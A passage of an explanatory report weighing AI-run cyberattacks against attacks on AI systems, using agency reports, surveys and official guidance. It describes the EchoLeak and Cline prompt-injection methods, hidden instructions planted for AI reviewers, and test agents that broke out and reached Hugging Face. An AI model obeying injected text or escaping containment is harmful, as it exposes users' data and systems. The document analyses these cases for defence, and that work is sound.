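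By 26 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed only five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water suppliers, and two of those succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that there was no major disruption and that no culprit is known.

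Four out of five can't be taken as the success rate of AI attacks in general, because victims came forward voluntarily and a company that blocks an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it. Two days earlier, the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* had said that every attack known to the agency had succeeded. The agency's director, Florian Schütz, agrees with his British counterparts about the cause. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw.

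Italy's national incident response team described larger attacks that week. According to The Hacker News, the team had directly observed cases in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours by combining software flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen passwords.

In mid-2026, AI agents undergoing security tests carried out break-ins, including one at the AI platform Hugging Face. No human attacker directed the agents, but the break-ins happened because AI developers failed to contain them, so these cases don't fit neatly on either side of the debate.

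### EchoLeak, a demonstration without known victims

The best-known attack on an AI system is EchoLeak, which researchers at the start-up Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and made public in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. The attack starts with an email to one employee, who doesn't have to open it. The email's instructions are worded as if for a person and never mention AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.

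Later, the employee asks Copilot about something the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material, and the email's instructions make it put the most sensitive details into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker. Microsoft had protections against this too, but the researchers wrote the link in a format that one filter missed and sent the request through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact.

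EchoLeak showed that an outsider could steal company data from a major product by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before the researchers published. No damage is known, and Microsoft said no customer had been affected.

### Cline, an injection with real victims

In February 2026, an attacker harmed real users through an AI agent. Cline is a coding assistant with millions of users. Its developers had set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anybody could file on Cline's public GitHub page. The agent read the title of each report as part of its prompt, and it had permission to run commands.

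The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use a title to instruct the agent to install a package of the attacker's choosing. The package could then plant files in temporary storage that Cline's publishing system also used. The next time that system ran, it would load the files and expose the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. Khan said he warned the developers at the start of January but got no useful reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. The developers quickly removed the agent but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials.

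On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the program also got OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent that can have wide access to a computer. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times. According to Khan, someone else had found Khan's test of the attack and used it against Cline itself.

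Khan's demonstration showed that an attacker could have sent malware to a very large number of programmers. The actual attack did much less damage than that, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and there is no public evidence that the attacker used it to steal anything. Prompt injection was only the first step. The attacker also needed two conventional security failures, the shared storage and a credential that the developers should have cancelled.

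### Criminal interest in injection

Criminals have started using prompt injection, but the known examples so far are crude. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware prototype containing text that told any AI system examining it to report no malware. The models Check Point tried weren't fooled. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, including a scam advertisement that tried to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Google researchers who searched archived web pages found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were unsophisticated. These reports are evidence of attempts, but a hidden instruction on a web page does harm only if an agent reads and follows it.

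State hackers seem to have been slower to target AI products. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen the most capable hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products. It had often seen private companies try to copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions, but such copying harms the model's owner rather than its users.

Other criminals attack AI software without injecting prompts. In its May report, Google described a group, TeamPCP, that tampered with software components AI applications depend on. The group then tried to move from the compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network, for purposes including ransomware and extortion. By the definitions here, this is an attack on an AI system, but it works like any other attack on a software supplier.

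### How complete the two records are

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the largest public list of attacks by AI. It collects published reports in which someone states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026, before the British and Swiss announcements.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
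| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

In most of the 289 cases, AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning an executive's voice for a phone call. The share in which AI did part of the attack itself (right-hand column) rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This share is more informative than the total, because more reporting could explain much of the growth in the total but is less likely to explain the rise in the share. Journalists and security companies may still prefer to write about the most autonomous attacks, which would inflate the share.

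The list grades 146 entries as confirmed, but only 57 have two or more independent publishers. An entry can count as confirmed because the company that made the model says so and supplies evidence. Beaumont and Tentler found this type of evidence inadequate. The list also includes cases that aren't really attacks by AI, such as criminals stealing access to other people's AI accounts.

There is no equally good list of attacks on AI systems. The incident records behind the OWASP ranking mix reported flaws with actual harm, so they can't serve as one. The record of attacks by AI is also incomplete. When an attacker uses a commercial model, every request goes to the company that runs it, and staff there can read the requests and close the account. But they can't see attackers who run open models on their own computers, as the operators of exploit_agent partly did.

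The victim of an injection may see no sign of it. In the example of the email agent, the mail server records only a message sent by an authorised program, and an owner who later loses the shopping account will probably blame a weak password. Real attackers could presumably also stop the agent from mentioning harmful actions in its final reply, as the Gray Swan contestants did.

Injections may therefore be common even though few have been recorded, but the small number makes it less plausible that they have caused a series of very large thefts. A company that loses millions of dollars will usually investigate, and investigators would have had a good chance of tracing at least a few such losses to an agent. Stolen data can go unnoticed for years, so undetected injections are more likely to have exposed private information.

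## What surveys, losses and official advice say about priorities

Public incident lists leave out attacks that victims don't disclose. Surveys reach some of those victims, and a few surveys cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks by AI.

### IBM's two figures

For the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of what data breaches cost, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, up from 16% in the 2025 edition, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. IBM also reports that more than 20% of the organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications. A law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives that share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

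The figures for attacks by AI (25%) and breaches of AI systems (21%) can't be compared directly. The 25% is a share of malicious breaches, which excludes those caused by employee mistakes or system failures, while the 21% is a share of all 602 organisations. IBM's 2025 edition put the malicious share of breaches at 51%. If that share was about the same in 2026, AI-enabled attacks caused roughly 13% of all breaches (0.25 × 0.51), or about 77 of the 602, compared with 126 organisations that had a breach of an AI system. AI-enabled attacks would be more common only if more than 84% of all breaches were malicious.

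This still assumes that "malicious breaches" is the right base. In ITPro's quotation from the 2025 edition, attackers used AI in 16% of "data breaches", and Baker Donelson describes the 2026 figure as a share of organisations. If IBM meant all breaches, the figure for attacks by AI is higher than the one for attacks on AI systems after all.

A company can usually find out that someone broke into its AI application, but it often has to guess whether the intruder used AI. Many of the breaches of AI systems had little to do with how models work. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Defences against prompt injection would not have prevented the cloud breaches.

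Growth and cost don't show which problem is bigger either. The AI-enabled share rose by 56% in a year, and the share with a breached AI system rose by about 62%. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Baker Donelson reports a cost of $6.07 million for the costliest type of attack on AI systems, in which attackers extract sensitive data from a model.

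IBM, which sells AI, security software and consulting, says in its announcement that AI security tools cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million. But companies that buy such tools may lose less in a breach because they are better run. The study ended in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September that the NCSC described on 24 November.

### What executives worry about

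The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* seems to show concern shifting towards the weaknesses of AI systems. In the 2025 edition, 47% of respondents named the advance of "adversarial capabilities" as their top concern about generative AI, and 22% named data leaks. In the 2026 edition, adversarial capabilities fell to 29% and data leaks rose to 34%.

But a data leak need not involve an attacker. An employee can cause one by pasting customer records into a chatbot, and the World Economic Forum itself writes of "unintended exposure". Greetham's *How is AI Growth Making Cybersecurity a Boardroom Priority?* reports that only 13% chose the survey's separate option for the security of AI systems themselves. Attacks on AI would therefore have 47% if every leak counted as one and 13% if none did, against 29% for attacks by AI. The true figure is probably nearer 13%, because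 such accidents are so easy to cause.

The question also covered only generative AI, so respondents could not name other risks, such as unpatched servers. Elsewhere in the survey, 31% named legacy infrastructure as one of their greatest obstacles to resilience. Respondents answered before most of the events of 2026, and they reported worries rather than losses.

### Is fraud the main harm?

In the same survey, 77% of respondents said online fraud and phishing had increased. The World Economic Forum found that chief executives worry more about fraud, while heads of security worry more about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment.

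The best figures on losses come from the FBI's complaint centre, which received about a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of almost $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, and those victims lost roughly $893 million. That is only 4% of the total, but far more than anyone is known to have stolen through prompt injection. The true figure could be higher, because victims often can't tell that AI wrote a message or cloned a voice. But many of these frauds would have worked without AI.

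In a 2024 trial, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. A generic phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click a link. Emails that human experts tailored to each person got 54%, and so did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. The groups were small, and the trial measured clicks, which don't always lead to theft. But the AI matched the experts at a task that normally takes them a lot of time, so criminals who once sent everyone the same message can now tailor each one.

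The best-known single loss was at Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. But the employee then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes, and sent about $25 million in 15 transfers. Arup said that the criminals had not compromised its systems, so patching its servers would not have prevented the loss, though a phone call to the real finance chief might have.

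Whether such cases count as attacks by AI may decide the comparison. This report counts them. In IBM's study, deepfake impersonation made up 45% of AI-enabled attacks and AI-written phishing another 19%, according to Baker Donelson. Without those two groups, AI-enabled attacks fall from 25% of malicious breaches to 9%, or under 5% of all breaches if half were malicious. That is well below the 21% for breaches of AI systems. But excluding both groups entirely is too strict, because an attacker may use a cloned voice to get a password from the help desk and then break in. A finance director has good reason to count fraud, while an engineer choosing between fixing servers and restricting an agent can reasonably leave out fraud that neither would prevent.

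### Two claims about ransomware

In 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, which sells risk-management software, said that about 80% of ransomware attacks involved AI. They had looked at some 2,800 incidents and attributed that share to gangs they believed used AI, which doesn't show that AI played a part in each attack. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's account of the Chinese spying operation, objected that the paper labelled almost every major gang an AI user without evidence. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn. By then others had repeated the number as fact, including SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI*, which called AI "today's norm in ransomware attacks".

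CBS News reported a similar figure in October 2026, under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. It comes from a survey by Semperis (2026), which sells ransomware protection and recovery services. The 84% is the share of surveyed victims who said that criminals had used AI against them. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Semperis questioned 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

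The headline therefore presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The two can differ a lot, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. A company that saw signs of AI in only one of three attacks could truthfully answer yes. The use of AI may also be minor, such as a gang translating its ransom note with a chatbot.

If the 84% figure from 1,200 respondents is right, this survey alone found about 1,000 victims of AI-assisted ransomware. A month later, the largest public list of attacks by AI had 289 entries of all types. The list surely misses most cases, but many of the respondents were probably guessing. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covers another survey with the same weakness, since victims rarely know how well an attack would have gone without AI.

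People who would put attacks on AI systems first could also cite Semperis. According to CBS News, 44% of the victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. That is about twice IBM's 21%, but it could include cases where intruders had already broken in and then used the company's AI assistant to search for valuable files.

### How the NCSC's warnings changed

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects the threat from hackers. In January 2024, it wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. British intelligence agencies use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. The NCSC expected AI to improve familiar methods, especially phishing, rather than produce new ones.

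In May 2025, the NCSC extended the forecast to 2027. It expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw being announced and attackers first using it, but thought fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The fully automated framework that Google found in November 2026 exploited known flaws in websites, so the forecast holds only if that doesn't count as advanced. In the same assessment, the NCSC warned that organisations were giving attackers more targets by building AI into their systems. In an accompanying announcement, it told organisations to deploy AI tools securely and keep protecting everything else.

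The third assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review, published the same month, the agency calls it "highly likely" (a probability of 80% to 90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). In June, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of attackers using AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, NCSC expects attackers to pursue the same goals as before, but with more speed, scale and efficiency.

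The forecasts have become more specific, and they still focus on ordinary weaknesses. However, the agency set out to assess how hackers will use AI, so the three documents can't be used to rank that danger against attacks on AI systems.

The annual review has firmer evidence about how attackers get in. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote-access service, all of which are methods much older than ChatGPT.

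The four categories describe how attackers got in, so the 88% could include attacks carried out by AI. For example, an AI agent that breaks into an unpatched server falls into the first category. The figure is better evidence about what to protect, because attacks that began by hijacking an AI system can make up at most 12% of incidents, unless the NCSC counted a malicious email to an AI agent as phishing.

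The review is more hopeful about defence than Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who argued in September that attackers had more to gain from AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their networks and can monitor and change them, but that they need investment and discipline to benefit. Both views can be right if most organisations have not yet used their advantage.

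### Official advice on securing AI

Other official guidance deals with AI systems directly. The broadest is the Cyber AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks by AI. For each part, NIST suggests a priority for each outcome in its general cybersecurity framework, such as keeping an inventory of equipment or controlling who has access. Organisations can therefore see where one piece of work serves several purposes. NIST doesn't say which of the three parts should come first.

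The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued narrower advice with its allies. Their May 2025 guidance on AI data is mostly about data poisoning. In it, they advised organisations to record where their data came from, use digital signatures to detect tampering, and check outside data before training on it. In 2026, CISA and agencies from allied countries advised organisations using AI agents to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and make sure that people can reverse what an agent does.

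Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. They include assessing threats such as data poisoning, keeping humans responsible and monitoring how a system behaves in use. Much of the code, such as tracking assets, securing suppliers and installing updates, would be familiar to anyone who runs an ordinary server.

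None of these bodies tells organisations to postpone one problem until they have solved the other. That is sensible for guidance that has to suit everyone, but it isn't much help to a firm with a small budget.

### A firm with old servers and a new agent

A hypothetical firm has 200 employees and two IT staff. Its file-transfer and remote-access servers are several years old and reachable from the internet, and the maker of the file-transfer program no longer issues fixes. Last month the firm gave its managers an email agent that can read their mail, search shared files and send messages.

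If the IT staff put attacks by AI first, they would start with the servers and deal with the agent later. They would take the file-transfer server off the internet and replace it, install every available fix on the other server, and require a second login check for remote access. From then on, they would aim to install urgent fixes within days.

A firm that put attacks on AI systems first would begin with its AI agent's permissions. It would stop the agent from sending anything outside the firm without a manager's approval, block other ways for data to leave, such as web links and images, and keep the agent away from password-reset messages and confidential folders. The firm might cite Baker Donelson's report that 92% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure would be more persuasive alongside the equivalent figure for organisations that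 had no incident.

Several measures help with both problems:

| Measure | Against an attack by AI | Against an attack on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give each account and machine only the access it needs | An intruder on one server can't easily reach the rest of the network | A hijacked agent can't open files unrelated to its job |
| Confirm payments by calling a known number | Staff can catch a cloned voice or a fake video call | Staff can catch a false payment request sent by the agent |
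| Keep logs, and have someone read them | Staff may notice automated scanning early | Staff may notice unusual searches or messages |
| Keep offline backups and practise restoring them | The firm can recover from ransomware | The firm can recover files that the agent deleted |

The order of work should depend on how long each fix takes as well as how large each danger is. Replacing the file-transfer server could take months, because customers and other programs depend on it, while restricting the agent might take an afternoon. The IT staff could sensibly restrict the agent first, even if they think the servers are much more likely to let an attacker in. They could also switch the agent off until they have time to set it up properly, since the firm managed without it until last month.
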